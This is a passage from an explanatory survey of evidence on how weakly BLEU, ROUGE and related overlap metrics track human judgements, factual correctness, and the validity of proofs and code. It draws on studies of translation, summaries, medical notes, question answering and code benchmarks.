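The correction removes one or two systems from each row. In English–German, that is enough to lower a metric's correlation from what appears near-perfect to what Reiter would call medium. The most extreme case was YiSi-2, a neural metric that compares a translation with its source text, whose English–German correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01. But removing a system can also hide a real mistake. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored a bad system too high, and leaving that system out hides the error. Mathur and colleagues therefore caution against reporting only the corrected figure.

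Comparisons among a few similar systems are unstable too. Among the German–English systems that people ranked second to fifth, BLEU agreed perfectly with the human scores. Among the top four, which include three of the same systems, the correlation was −1. Mathur and colleagues attributed much of this instability to small samples. They found similar jumps at every level of quality, although the WMT organisers had suggested that metrics might be failing on high-quality translation.

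The averaging model also predicts weaker correlations when systems are close in quality. If the variance in the systems' quality is 0.25 instead of 1, and the bias and noise stay the same, the correlation after 1,000 answers drops from 0.69 to 0.43. Researchers can therefore raise a correlation just by including a wider range of quality. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) did this openly in *Beyond N-Grams*. The human ratings of summaries in their first attempt were too tightly clustered, so they deliberately damaged a third of the summaries. This is a reasonable way to test whether a metric detects damage, but the resulting correlation may not hold for ordinary output, where the differences are smaller.

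Mathur and colleagues tested how often the system with the higher BLEU score was the better one, using 1,362 pairs of systems and testing both the BLEU scores and the human ratings for statistical significance. When the BLEU difference was not significant, people still judged one system better in half of the pairs. When it was significant but under three points, the human ratings did not differ significantly for more than half of the pairs. Even at three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of one or two points, which matched a real improvement only about half the time.

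### BLEU in the 2024 and 2025 competitions

WMT also runs a contest for metrics. Recent contests have replaced Pearson correlations with measures of how well a metric agrees with people about which of two systems, or two translations of the same text, is better. These figures are not comparable with those in the tables above, and a value around 0.5 is much less impressive than it would be for a correlation.

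*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) ranked BLEU 23rd of 26 metrics, with an average of 0.589, compared with 0.725 for the best metric. Professional translators or trained raters marked the individual errors in each translation, with five points for a major error and one for most minor ones, so the human scores were closer to a count of mistakes than to a general impression.

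The contest included a control that uses only the source text, so it must give every translation of the same text the same score. At answer level, where metrics can also predict ties, the control predicts a tie for every pair and is correct whenever the human scores are tied.

| Answer-level agreement, 2024 | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.431 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
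| Control that never sees the translation | 0.429 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
| xCOMET | 0.530 | 0.688 | 0.510 |

BLEU did no better than the control. The figure of 0.680 for English–Spanish mostly reflects how often the raters had no preference between two translations. At system level, BLEU did much better than the control for English–German and Japanese–Chinese, as the averaging model would predict, but worse for English–Spanish (0.512 against 0.580).

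In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report an average of 0.657 for BLEU, with 0.770 at system level and 0.543 at answer level. BLEU's average was higher than those of COMET-22 (0.624) and MetricX-25 (0.621), two neural metrics trained on human ratings, although COMET-22 had been far ahead of BLEU in 2024. At answer level, BLEU also beat GPT-4.1 used as an LLM judge (0.489), but GPT-4.1 was much better at ranking systems (0.849).

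Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and offer several possible reasons. The organisers had chosen difficult source texts in longer, and therefore fewer, passages. They had also gone from three language pairs to 16, with a wider range of translation quality. The neural metrics may have correlated less well with human judgments because some developers now train translation systems to score well on them. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed, at 0.769. Part of BLEU's recovery was therefore due to this training lowering the neural metrics' figures.

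BLEU still depended on the quality of its references. Its average system-level agreement with human raters was 0.151 lower on language pairs where the raters ranked the reference translation well down the list than on pairs where they ranked it first. Several LLM judges that used no reference did better on the pairs with poor references, by up to 0.20.

Despite its good average, BLEU was also unreliable at detecting very bad translations. For six languages, Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could pick out translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100, using whichever cut-off worked best. They measured this with F1, which balances finding the bad translations against avoiding false alarms. For Serbian, where some systems had written in the wrong alphabet, BLEU scored 18% and a second human rater 86%. For Bhojpuri, BLEU scored 39% and the second rater 78%. BLEU did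 much better on Egyptian Arabic, scoring 80% to the second rater's 98%.

### What the judges were asked

A metric can correlate well with ratings of overall quality without measuring accuracy at all. Suppose judges weight fluency and accuracy equally when rating overall quality, and the two are uncorrelated and vary equally. A metric that correlates at 0.8 with fluency and 0 with accuracy will then correlate at 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, with overall quality. A study that reported only the 0.57 would not show that the metric fails to measure accuracy.

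Even a rating of accuracy may not measure truth. The judges in the NIST evaluation rated adequacy by how much of the reference translation's meaning the candidate expressed, without seeing the Arabic source. If the reference contained a mistake, a candidate that repeated it would score well with both the judges and BLEU.

*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Yari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 metrics with human ratings of separate qualities in six Indian languages. Two native speakers rated each translation for adequacy and fluency, and each summary for faithfulness to the article, focus, coverage and coherence. The qualities the metrics tracked best depended on the task. In translation, the metrics agreed best with fluency. In summarisation, they agreed well with coverage and focus, and less well with coherence.

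The result for summaries is weaker evidence that ROUGE tracks factual correctness than it may seem. The ratings for faithfulness, focus and coverage were strongly correlated, so a metric that tracked coverage would also appear to track faithfulness. Yari and colleagues also tried 48 versions of ROUGE and kept the one that agreed best with the human ratings, which tends to inflate the agreement. When they removed outlying ratings, the agreement with faithfulness generally fell, so a few extreme summaries had accounted for part of it.

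Human judges disagree with each other, which limits how high an answer-level correlation can go. For the faithfulness of Tamil summaries, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.45, even after the researchers had discarded the summaries on which raters disagreed most. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of their two scores has a reliability of 2 × 0.45/1.45, or 0.62, and a perfect metric would have a correlation of only √0.62, or 0.79, with that average. Disagreement between judges therefore partly explains a modest correlation, but it cannot explain one of 0.1 or 0.2.

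Very few studies tested whether a text was useful to its readers. In Reiter's collection of 34 papers, only one compared system-level BLEU scores with how well people performed a task, and all of its correlations were low or negative. None of the papers measured effects on real users outside a study.

### Differences between languages

BLEU and ROUGE count exact word matches, so their scores depend on how a language builds its words. Most Chinese and Yoruba words have a single part that does not change. In fusional languages, one ending carries several pieces of grammar. The "-ó" in the Spanish "habló" ("he or she spoke") marks both the past tense and the third person singular. Arabic and Hebrew words combine even more grammatical information. A candidate that uses the right verb in a different form gets no credit for that word.

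Mondshine and colleagues compared overlap scores with human ratings of news summaries in eight languages, using 400 articles per language, two summaries of each article and three raters per summary. The scores agreed less with the ratings in fusional languages than in the others. Earlier work had found a negative correlation between ROUGE and human ratings in Hebrew. Splitting words into smaller units before counting matches improved agreement considerably and could turn a negative correlation positive, so the weak agreement was partly due to how the text was prepared.

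The study is good evidence that a correlation found in English may not carry over to Hebrew or Ukrainian. It provides no direct evidence about factual correctness in any of the three languages, because its raters judged coherence and completeness. The raters also agreed only moderately with one another.

### The noise floor

Any two English texts of similar length share some words, so even unrelated texts have an overlap score above zero. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline in *RECOM*. They had five open models (7 to 10 billion parameters each) answer 11,528 questions from AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions. They scored each answer against every direct reply that people posted and kept the best match. Then they shuffled the answers so that each was paired with the replies to a different question, and scored them again.

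| | Correct question (range over five models) | Wrong question (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-1 (single words only) | 21.1–22.6% | 16.6% |
| BLEU-4 | 2.3–3.8% | 1.5% |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 16.7–21.8% | 12.3% |

Answers kept about three quarters of their BLEU-1 score when they were shuffled so that they had nothing to do with the question. This is partly because questions had many replies, typically 14 and on average 56, so even an irrelevant answer had many chances to resemble one of them. Shuffling lowered the score by about five points, less than the standard deviation of 7 to 12 points among a single model's answers. The gap is clear over thousands of answers, but one answer's BLEU-1 score is weak evidence that the answer is even on topic. By contrast, three LLM judges that rated relevance from 1 to 5 gave the real answers averages of 4.1 to 4.6 and the shuffled ones about 1.2.

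The scores also barely separated the five models. The largest difference between any two was less than 0.14 standard deviations on BLEU-1 and 0.40 on ROUGE-L. The order also changed with the metric, with Llama-3.1 ahead of Mistral on BLEU-1 but behind it on BLEU-4. The LLM judges separated the models only weakly too, so the scores may have been close because the five models were about equally good.

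AskReddit questions are mostly about opinions and experiences, and the replies include jokes and anecdotes. The questions usually have no correct answer, so RECOM tests whether a score separates relevant answers from irrelevant ones, not true answers from false ones.

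## How well do overlap scores track factual correctness?

To test whether an overlap score tracks factual correctness, researchers need people to rate accuracy separately from fluency and general quality. Few studies do this. Three of the studies below report BLEU's correlation with people's judgements of accuracy, which was −0.28, 0.22 and 0.51.

Part of that spread comes from differences in what studies meant by "accurate". Raters often check only whether a text agrees with its source data or document, which researchers call faithfulness or support, and not whether it is true.

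### Weather forecasts

Wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs are short and consist mostly of numbers and compass directions, so an expert can check them against the data. One begins "SSW 16-20 GRADUALLY BACKING SSE", which means that a south-south-westerly wind of 16 to 20 knots will gradually shift anticlockwise to south-south-east. Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, compared such forecasts from professional forecasters and six computer systems.

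Fourteen experts saw the raw data and rated two texts from each source on a seven-point scale, once for clarity and readability and once for accuracy and appropriateness. Three meteorologists wrote reference forecasts from the same data. Reiter and Belz then correlated each source's metric score with its average ratings.

| Metric | Correlation with clarity | Correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
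| BLEU | 0.58 | −0.28 |
| NIST (BLEU with more weight on rare n-grams) | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.40 | −0.38 |
| ROUGE-SU4 (includes word pairs with gaps) | 0.43 | −0.31 |
| Edit distance | 0.57 | −0.29 |

Every metric correlated positively with clarity and slightly negatively with accuracy. Two systems account for the negative correlations. The experts rated SumTime, a system built on hand-written rules, as the most accurate source and a simple template system second, but BLEU ranked them fifth and last. These were the only two systems that selected which wind changes to report, while the other four took their content from the professional forecast and generated only the wording.

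Among the five sources that shared the same content, BLEU correlated at 0.50 with accuracy and 0.86 with clarity. BLEU therefore worked best when the facts were fixed in advance and only the phrasing could vary, whereas a system that answers a technical question also has to choose its facts.

The reference forecasts show why choosing which facts to report causes trouble for overlap scores. Working from the same data for the morning of 6 October 2000, the three meteorologists gave the opening wind as "N-NW 12-17", "NW-NNW 12-15" and "W-NNW 12-16". One of them mentioned two later changes in the wind, while the template system listed four. An accurate forecast can match few of the n-grams in any reference, and no source in this experiment had a BLEU score above 0.28.

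Reiter and Belz also counted how often a metric's scores matched the significant differences between sources. The experts found SumTime significantly more accurate than four other sources, but BLEU scored it higher than only one of them. For clarity, BLEU matched all three significant differences.

With seven sources, a correlation of −0.28 could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that a higher BLEU score means a less accurate forecast. The raters may also have mixed up clarity and accuracy a little, because their individual ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.58. And since the accuracy rating included appropriateness, a forecast could lose points for reporting the wrong things as well as for false statements. Reiter and Belz concluded that such metrics can, with caution, estimate how well a text is written, but should not be used to judge its content.

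An earlier study of computer-written paraphrases found nearly the opposite. As Reiter and Belz recount, Stent, Marge and Singhai (2005) found that metrics tracked whether a paraphrase kept the meaning but not its fluency. The only reference was the original sentence, so a system that changed less scored higher and also had fewer chances to alter the meaning.

Reiter and Belz also describe experiments in which people used a computer-written description to pick out an object. None of the automatic metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, correlated significantly with readers' speed or mistakes. But human judgements of whether the description had adequate content correlated strongly with how often readers picked the right object.

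### Summaries and doctors' notes

ROUGE was long the standard score for summaries. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey that Reiter cites in *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, found that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE.

*Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) points to two early warnings about overlap scores. In 2020, Joshua Maynez and colleagues showed that summarisation models often added content the source did not support and still received high ROUGE scores. The 2021 paper on FRANK, a benchmark for testing factuality metrics, reported the same pattern.

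Reiter encountered this problem when a master's student showed him summaries from several popular models. The ROUGE scores were good, but all the summaries were deeply flawed, many because they contained invented content. The student found this hard to accept because every summarisation paper he had read relied on ROUGE.

Reiter also describes a more systematic test by his student Francesco Moramarco and colleagues, in which doctors corrected computer-written notes of patient consultations before releasing them. The researchers recorded how long the corrections took and how many inventions and omissions each note contained, and the two measures were closely related. They then compared both with metrics that included seven versions of ROUGE.

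The best predictor was Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It predicted both mistakes and editing time better than every version of ROUGE. Its correlation with editing time was 0.55 when the reference was a note written by a person, higher than any other metric's. That still leaves 70% of the variation unexplained and is below Reiter's minimum of 0.70.

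Edit distance may have done better because it resembles the task, since a doctor who corrects a note also inserts, deletes and replaces text. The 0.55 figure is indirect evidence about accuracy, because doctors may spend some of their editing time on style. But if ROUGE is worse than a simple count of character edits at predicting mistakes in medical notes, its n-grams and subsequences add little information about accuracy.

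### Hotel highlights, and overlap with the source

Since then, many researchers have switched from comparing summaries with reference summaries to comparing them with their sources. Some use an entailment model, a neural network trained to judge whether one text follows from another. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared this approach with simple word counts and found the strongest evidence in favour of overlap scores.

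The researchers studied hotel highlights, short advertising lines that a language model writes from a hotel's description. Thirty people judged whether each of 120 highlights contained an invention or a contradiction. After excluding everyone who had missed a planted error, the researchers had 19 to 22 judgements for each highlight. They then measured how closely each metric agreed with the share of people who saw an error.

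| Comparison of highlight and description | Spearman's ρ |
| --- | --- |
| Entailment model | 0.67 |
| Share of words in common | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L (F-measure) | 0.41 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings (LaBSE) | 0.12 |

Plain word overlap did almost as well as the entailment model, and with 120 highlights the gap between 0.63 and 0.67 is too small to mean much. BLEU and ROUGE-L did worse than plain word overlap, probably because they also reward matching word order, while a good highlight should reword the description.

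These scores measure a highlight's overlap with the source rather than with a reference highlight. Invented details usually introduce words that the source doesn't contain. One highlight for a hotel in Dubai described views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Those names don't belong in a description of Dubai, so the false claim reduces the highlight's overlap with the source. If the comparison were instead with a highlight that another person had written about the same hotel's beach, a true statement about the swimming pool would lose just as many matches.

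Overlap with the source can miss contradictions, because they can reuse the source's own words. Schmidtová and colleagues note that a negation can easily fool the method. Contradictions were also rare in this task. In a second round with 496 highlights, annotators marked information not found in the description in 20%, misleading statements in 19% and contradictions in 7%. Those percentages are rough, because only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and slightly over half of the marked passages that specialists sampled contained no error. In a field where the typical error is a wrong number or a missing "not", word overlap would probably do worse than it did here.

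The entailment result depended heavily on the choice of model. An older entailment model correlated at only 0.08 with the human judgements, while the newer one, trained on more data, correlated at 0.67.

The hotel study therefore supports a limited use of overlap. If a system has to answer from a given document, such as a manual, the share of the answer's words that appear in the document is a quick check for invented content. A question answered from general knowledge has no such document, and a reference answer is a poor replacement because it contains only the facts that one writer chose to mention.

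### Expert ratings of answers about plants

In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia and colleagues tested a system that reads a botanical description in French and answers questions about it, such as the colour of the hairs on a leaf. They built it on the open models Llama 2 and Llama 3 and trained it on 16,962 expert-checked question–answer pairs. A biodiversity expert rated 100 randomly chosen answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy and four other qualities.

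| Metric | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.42 |

All three metrics correlated more strongly with whether an answer addressed the question than with whether it was correct. None had a correlation above 0.20 with fluency, so fluency can't explain their correlation with accuracy. The figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 answers. For BLEU, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.02 to 0.40.

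The correlations are low partly because most of the answers were accurate. The average accuracy rating was 4.74 out of 5, so the expert deducted 26 points in total across the 100 answers. At least 74 answers therefore received full marks, and no metric can rank answers by accuracy when they all have the same rating. Metric scores still varied widely among these answers, mostly for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

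One question asked for the colour of the hairs on the underside of the leaflets. The reference was "The hairs are white." The system answered that the underside had fairly dense, semi-erect white hairs, which matches the description. The expert gave it 5 out of 5 for accuracy, but it scored 1.7 out of 100 on BLEU and 22.2 on ROUGE-L. Another question asked about the base of the leaf, but the reference also described the tip. An answer that correctly described only the base scored 8.2 on BLEU.

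The three answers that Nainia and colleagues print as examples are good evidence that a correct answer can get a low overlap score for saying more than the reference or for leaving out something irrelevant. They don't demonstrate the paper's claim that overlap scores can hide critical errors in scientific answers, because all three received full marks for accuracy. The study used a single expert, so we don't know how far a second would have agreed.

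### Long answers in medicine, finance and law

A system has more choice about which facts to include in a longer answer. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that benchmarks of long answers about finance and Chinese law have relied on ROUGE and similar scores. They cite a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues to warn that such scores may not correlate well with human evaluation. Their benchmark has 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, with reference answers that average 75 words.

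Chen and colleagues compared overlap scores with a more detailed factual check. They split the references into 4,467 facts, which people verified. For example, the answer to a question about taxing a vehicle in Northern Ireland contains four facts, one of which is that the owner needs a paper copy of the insurance certificate. A language model splits each candidate into single statements in the same way. A second model checks whether the reference supports or contradicts each statement, and whether the candidate covers each fact in the reference. Factual F1 combines the share of the candidate's statements that the reference supports with the share of the reference's facts that the candidate covers.

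Three annotators tested the procedure by judging 1,687 pairs of statements and texts, but people did not rate the answers directly. The second model's verdicts matched the annotators' majority judgment with an F1 of 83.6%. When Chen and colleagues replaced this model with GPT-4o, the scores rose by 8 to 10 points but the order of the systems hardly changed. Factual F1 is therefore a reasonable way to compare systems, though its absolute values mean little.

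Across the 13 models in the study, ROUGE-L and BLEU rise modestly with factual F1. Pearson's r with factual F1, calculated from the published averages for each model, is 0.32 for ROUGE-L and 0.51 for BLEU when the models answer a question on its own. When the question comes at the end of a conversation, the figures are 0.43 and 0.66. These correlations compare model averages over 801 answers each, so the correlations for single answers are probably lower.

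| Model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Factual F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 5.4 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.7 | 3.8 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4 | 1.5 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.2 | 1.6 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2 | 3.7 | 18.4 |

The table shows five of the 13 models, answering questions on their own. GPT-4o was first on all three measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was second on factual F1 but ninth on ROUGE-L. Llama 3.1 8B, the least factual model, was third on ROUGE-L. Llama scored nearly nine points higher on ROUGE-L than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's factual F1 was five points higher.

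Chen and colleagues noticed that ROUGE-L and BLEU undervalue models trained to reason step by step, such as DeepSeek-R1, even when only the final answer is scored. They suspect that reasoning training changes the style of the final answer. Length is another likely cause, because extra sentences lower the score even when they are true. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 674 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each correct fact, DeepSeek-R1 used 604 and GPT-4o used 226. If a 600-word answer contained all 75 words of a reference in the right order, its ROUGE-L recall would be 1, but its precision would be only 0.125 (75/600) and its F1 only 0.22.

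Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are all trained to reason, explain only part of the mismatch. Without them, factual F1's correlation with ROUGE-L drops from 0.32 to 0.24, and its correlation with BLEU stays at about 0.5. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from models like Llama 3.1 8B, which word their answers like the references but include fewer of the correct facts.

Another test is to move a question from the start of a conversation to the end, which changes a model's answers. BLEU fell for all 13 models and factual F1 fell for 12, so the two scores nearly always moved in the same direction. But the size of the drop in BLEU was a poor guide to the size of the drop in factual F1. GPT-4o lost 24% of its BLEU score and 3% of its factual F1, while QwQ-32B lost 4% of its BLEU score and almost 10% of its factual F1. Someone who relied on BLEU would have concluded that GPT-4o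 coped much worse with conversation than QwQ-32B, although its factual F1 fell less.

Factual F1 gives no credit for a true statement that the reference doesn't contain, which is one reason even GPT-4o scores only 29%. Both factual F1 and the overlap scores therefore reward candidates for choosing the same facts as the reference writer. *KnowMT-Bench* also has a separate score for contradictions with the reference, which is closer to a measure of false claims. In the published averages for questions asked on their own, the contradiction score has a correlation of −0.35 with ROUGE-L and −0.45 with BLEU, so more overlap goes with fewer contradictions, but again only loosely.

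### Metrics built to detect false claims

Replacing BLEU and ROUGE with a metric designed for factuality can also fail, because a metric that agrees with people on one dataset may not do so on another. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* when they tested several hallucination detectors on answers and chat responses that already had labels. Their comparison did not include ROUGE-L or BLEU.

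| Dataset | Critic | LLM judge | Knowledge BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia-based chat (BEGIN) | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Knowledge-based chat (HaluEval) | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Question answering (HaluEval) | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Critic is a classifier trained on chat data to spot unfaithful responses, and the judge was a GPT-4 model. Both have weighted F1 scores, for which guessing gives between 0.50 and 0.56. Knowledge BERTScore applies BERTScore to a response and its source text. Its figures are areas under the precision–recall curve, for which guessing gives 0.50, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

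Critic scored 0.83 on the BEGIN chats but below chance on HaluEval, so a developer who had validated it on BEGIN alone would have had good reason to trust it and would have been wrong about HaluEval. Knowledge BERTScore did best on HaluEval and worse than chance on BEGIN. The LLM judge was the most consistent but seldom outstanding.

Some of the good results were also misleading. On another BEGIN dataset, a metric called the consistency evaluator labelled 2,949 of 2,950 responses as hallucinated and still got a weighted F1 of 0.75. About 83% of the responses were hallucinated, so a program that labelled every response as hallucinated without reading it would have done as well. Its precision on hallucinated responses would be 0.83 and its recall 1, giving an F1 of 0.91. Its F1 on faithful responses would be 0. Weighting the two F1 scores by each class's share of the responses gives 0.83 ×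 0.91, or 0.75.

Kulkarni and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE-L to compare models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On FaithDial, a dataset of conversations based on given sources, tuning significantly reduced hallucinations as measured by both Critic and the LLM judge. ROUGE-L also changed significantly, but BLEU did not (p = 0.246).

Word overlap can also influence metrics that seem unrelated to it. Durmus and colleagues (2022), cited by Kulkarni and colleagues, found that many reference-free metrics for summaries and dialogue rely on shortcuts such as word overlap and length. A neural metric that has learned to associate copied words with faithful summaries may share some weaknesses of the scores it was supposed to replace.

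### Why the relation is positive but too weak to judge one answer

Overlap scores usually correlate positively with correctness, probably because many wrong answers address a different question, invent names or leave out most of the facts, and so share fewer words with the reference. But a single answer's length, wording and choice of facts can easily affect its score more than whether it is correct.

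To see how useful a weak correlation is in practice, suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, and someone discards the 200 with the lowest overlap scores. If the scores of the right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with the same spread but different averages, the correlation between score and correctness determines how many wrong answers this filter catches.

| Correlation with correctness | Wrong answers discarded | Wrong answers kept | Right answers discarded |
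| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (random) | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.29 (ROUGE-L, plants) | 79 | 121 | 121 |
| 0.51 (BLEU, hotel highlights) | 117 | 83 | 83 |
| 0.70 (Reiter's minimum) | 159 | 41 | 41 |

At a correlation of 0.29, the filter catches almost twice as many wrong answers as random selection would, but most of the answers it discards are right, and most of the wrong ones get through. Even at 0.51, more than 40% of the discarded answers are correct. The real studies measured correctness with graded ratings or shares of annotators instead of a simple right or wrong, so the table shows what correlations of this size mean but does not predict how those particular metrics would perform.

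The score gap that a given correlation implies also depends on the error rate. In this example, a correlation of 0.29 means that the average scores of right and wrong answers are about three quarters of a standard deviation apart. If the system improves until only 50 of its 1,000 answers are wrong and that gap stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.16. Discarding the 50 lowest-scoring answers would then remove eight or nine wrong answers and about 41 right ones. The gap would probably shrink too, because a better system's remaining errors are likely to be the small ones that overlap scores miss.

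## How well do overlap scores track whether code, proofs and explanations are valid?

Someone who knows the right date or unit can find a wrong one by checking a single place in a text. An invalid step is harder to find because it may look correct on its own. Its validity depends on what the other steps establish, and those steps may be many sentences away.

Suppose a 100-word proof begins "let x be a nonzero real number" and divides by x in its last line. Deleting "nonzero" makes the division invalid, because x could then be 0. But BLEU compares runs of at most four words, and no such run contains both the assumption and the division, so this deletion lowers the score no more than deleting a word from the middle of the proof.

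### An argument with its steps reversed

Suppose an argument has five steps of 20 words each, with no repeated words, and each step relies on the one before. Reversing the order of the steps without changing their wording puts the conclusion first and the premises last, so no step follows from what precedes it.

All 100 words still match, so ROUGE-1 is 1.0. The only n-grams that fail to match are those that run across one of the four boundaries between steps. Each boundary breaks one 2-gram, two 3-grams and three 4-grams, which gives:

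BLEU = (100/100 × 95/99 × 90/98 × 85/97)^(1/4) = 0.94

Reversing the whole argument lowers BLEU by six points out of 100, less than the eight-point drop from substituting three harmless synonyms in a text of the same length. With 40 words in each step, BLEU would be 0.97, because the text would be longer but still have only four boundaries between steps.

ROUGE-L falls much further, to 0.20, because the longest common subsequence is now a single step of 20 words. (Real texts repeat words such as "the", so the score would be slightly higher.)

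But ROUGE-L also penalizes harmless changes of order. Suppose steps 1 and 2 prove two separate facts that step 3 combines. Either could come first, but swapping them lowers ROUGE-L to 0.80. Swapping steps 4 and 5 puts the conclusion before the step that supports it, and ROUGE-L is again 0.80. BLEU is 0.97 in both cases.

### Two valid proofs with little in common

The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. One way to prove this is by induction, which means showing that the formula holds for 1 and that, whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Suppose this is the reference:

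"The formula gives 1 when n is 1. If it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1, because adding the next number raises the sum by n + 1 and the formula rises by the same amount. It therefore holds for every n."

Another proof pairs the numbers up:

If you write the numbers from 1 to n in a row and again in reverse order underneath, each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. The two rows together total n(n + 1), so the sum of the numbers is half of that.

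Both proofs are valid. The second shares ten of its 30 words with the first, mostly words like "the" and "n", and its longest shared phrase is "n plus one". Scored against the first, it gets a BLEU score of 0 and a ROUGE-L score of 0.18.

Suppose a student copies the induction proof but leaves out the first sentence. The rest no longer proves the formula, since it would work just as well for the false formula n(n + 1)/2 + 5, which also rises by n + 1 at each step. This broken proof scores 0.76 on BLEU and 0.88 on ROUGE-L. The missing sentence lowers both scores, but they would fall by the same amount if it had been an eight-word remark about the formula's history.

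### Programs that pass and fail their tests

Code provides the cleanest evidence about validity, because researchers can run a program instead of asking people to rate it. They write unit tests, each of which gives the program an input and checks the output. A common summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, then:

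pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If three of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@3 is 0.71. Researchers average pass@k over all the problems.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They computed each program's BLEU score against a reference solution. For the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the scores of passing and failing programs overlapped heavily. Failing programs often scored higher than passing ones, even though a failing program must behave differently from the reference on at least one input. *VerilogEval* (2023) found a similar overlap for two problems in Verilog, a language for designing computer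 chips.

Those plots cover only a few problems and don't measure how strong the relationship is. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) measures that strength for Codex's answers to HumanEval problems in four programming languages. The table shows Pearson's r between each score and whether the program was correct.

| Score | Java | Python | JavaScript | C++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
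| BLEU | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| MATCH | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Every correlation is positive, so passing programs tend to resemble the reference more. But even in Java, BLEU leaves more than 90% of the variation in correctness unexplained. MATCH, the researchers' own metric, is a neural network that compares a program with the task description. They trained it on programs labelled correct or incorrect, which gave it an advantage over the other metrics. Its results still show that a score can predict correctness on these problems much better than BLEU does.

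BLEU can also disagree with human ratings of code, even when comparing whole systems. In *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022), 16 programmers rated short Python solutions by how helpful they were, from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). Codex and a smaller model called TranX had nearly identical BLEU scores, 33.0 and 33.1, but the programmers' ratings, rescaled to 0–100, were 59.9 for Codex and 40.1 for TranX. ROUGE-L ranked all five models in the study in the same order as the programmers did.

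BLEU tracks the validity of code poorly partly because it rewards partial overlap, which is worth little in code. Asked to join the strings "a", "b" and "c", a baseline model wrote a line that built a set from "a", "b" and "b". The line joins nothing and has the wrong strings, but its BLEU score was 48 out of 100. Evtikhiev and colleagues compare a hypothetical model whose answers are all like this, scoring about 50 each, with another that is perfect half of the time and scores 0 otherwise. Both would average about 50, but only the second would be useful.

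### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to fix BLEU by adding information about how programs work. CodeBLEU is the average of four scores:

- ordinary BLEU;
- a single-word match that counts the language's keywords, such as "return", five times as much as other words;
- a syntax match, the share of the reference's grammatical structures that the candidate also contains, ignoring the names of variables;
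- a data-flow match, the share of the reference's links between variables (which value comes from where) that the candidate also contains.

The data-flow match is the part of CodeBLEU closest to logic. Ren and colleagues show why they added it with the example of a function that should return the mean of a list but returns the wrong variable. The function's BLEU score is 95.5 and its syntax match is 100, so only the data-flow match can expose the mistake. But it makes up only a quarter of the CodeBLEU score. If the keyword match were also about 95, the total would stay above 70 even with a data-flow match of 0.

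CodeBLEU's changes to BLEU do help with renamed variables. In another example from the CodeBLEU paper, a correct program differs from the reference only in the name of one variable. It scores 68 or 76 on BLEU and 84 or 88 on CodeBLEU (the paper gives two figures for each). A program with several real errors scores 75 on BLEU and 70 on CodeBLEU, so only CodeBLEU clearly separates the two programs.

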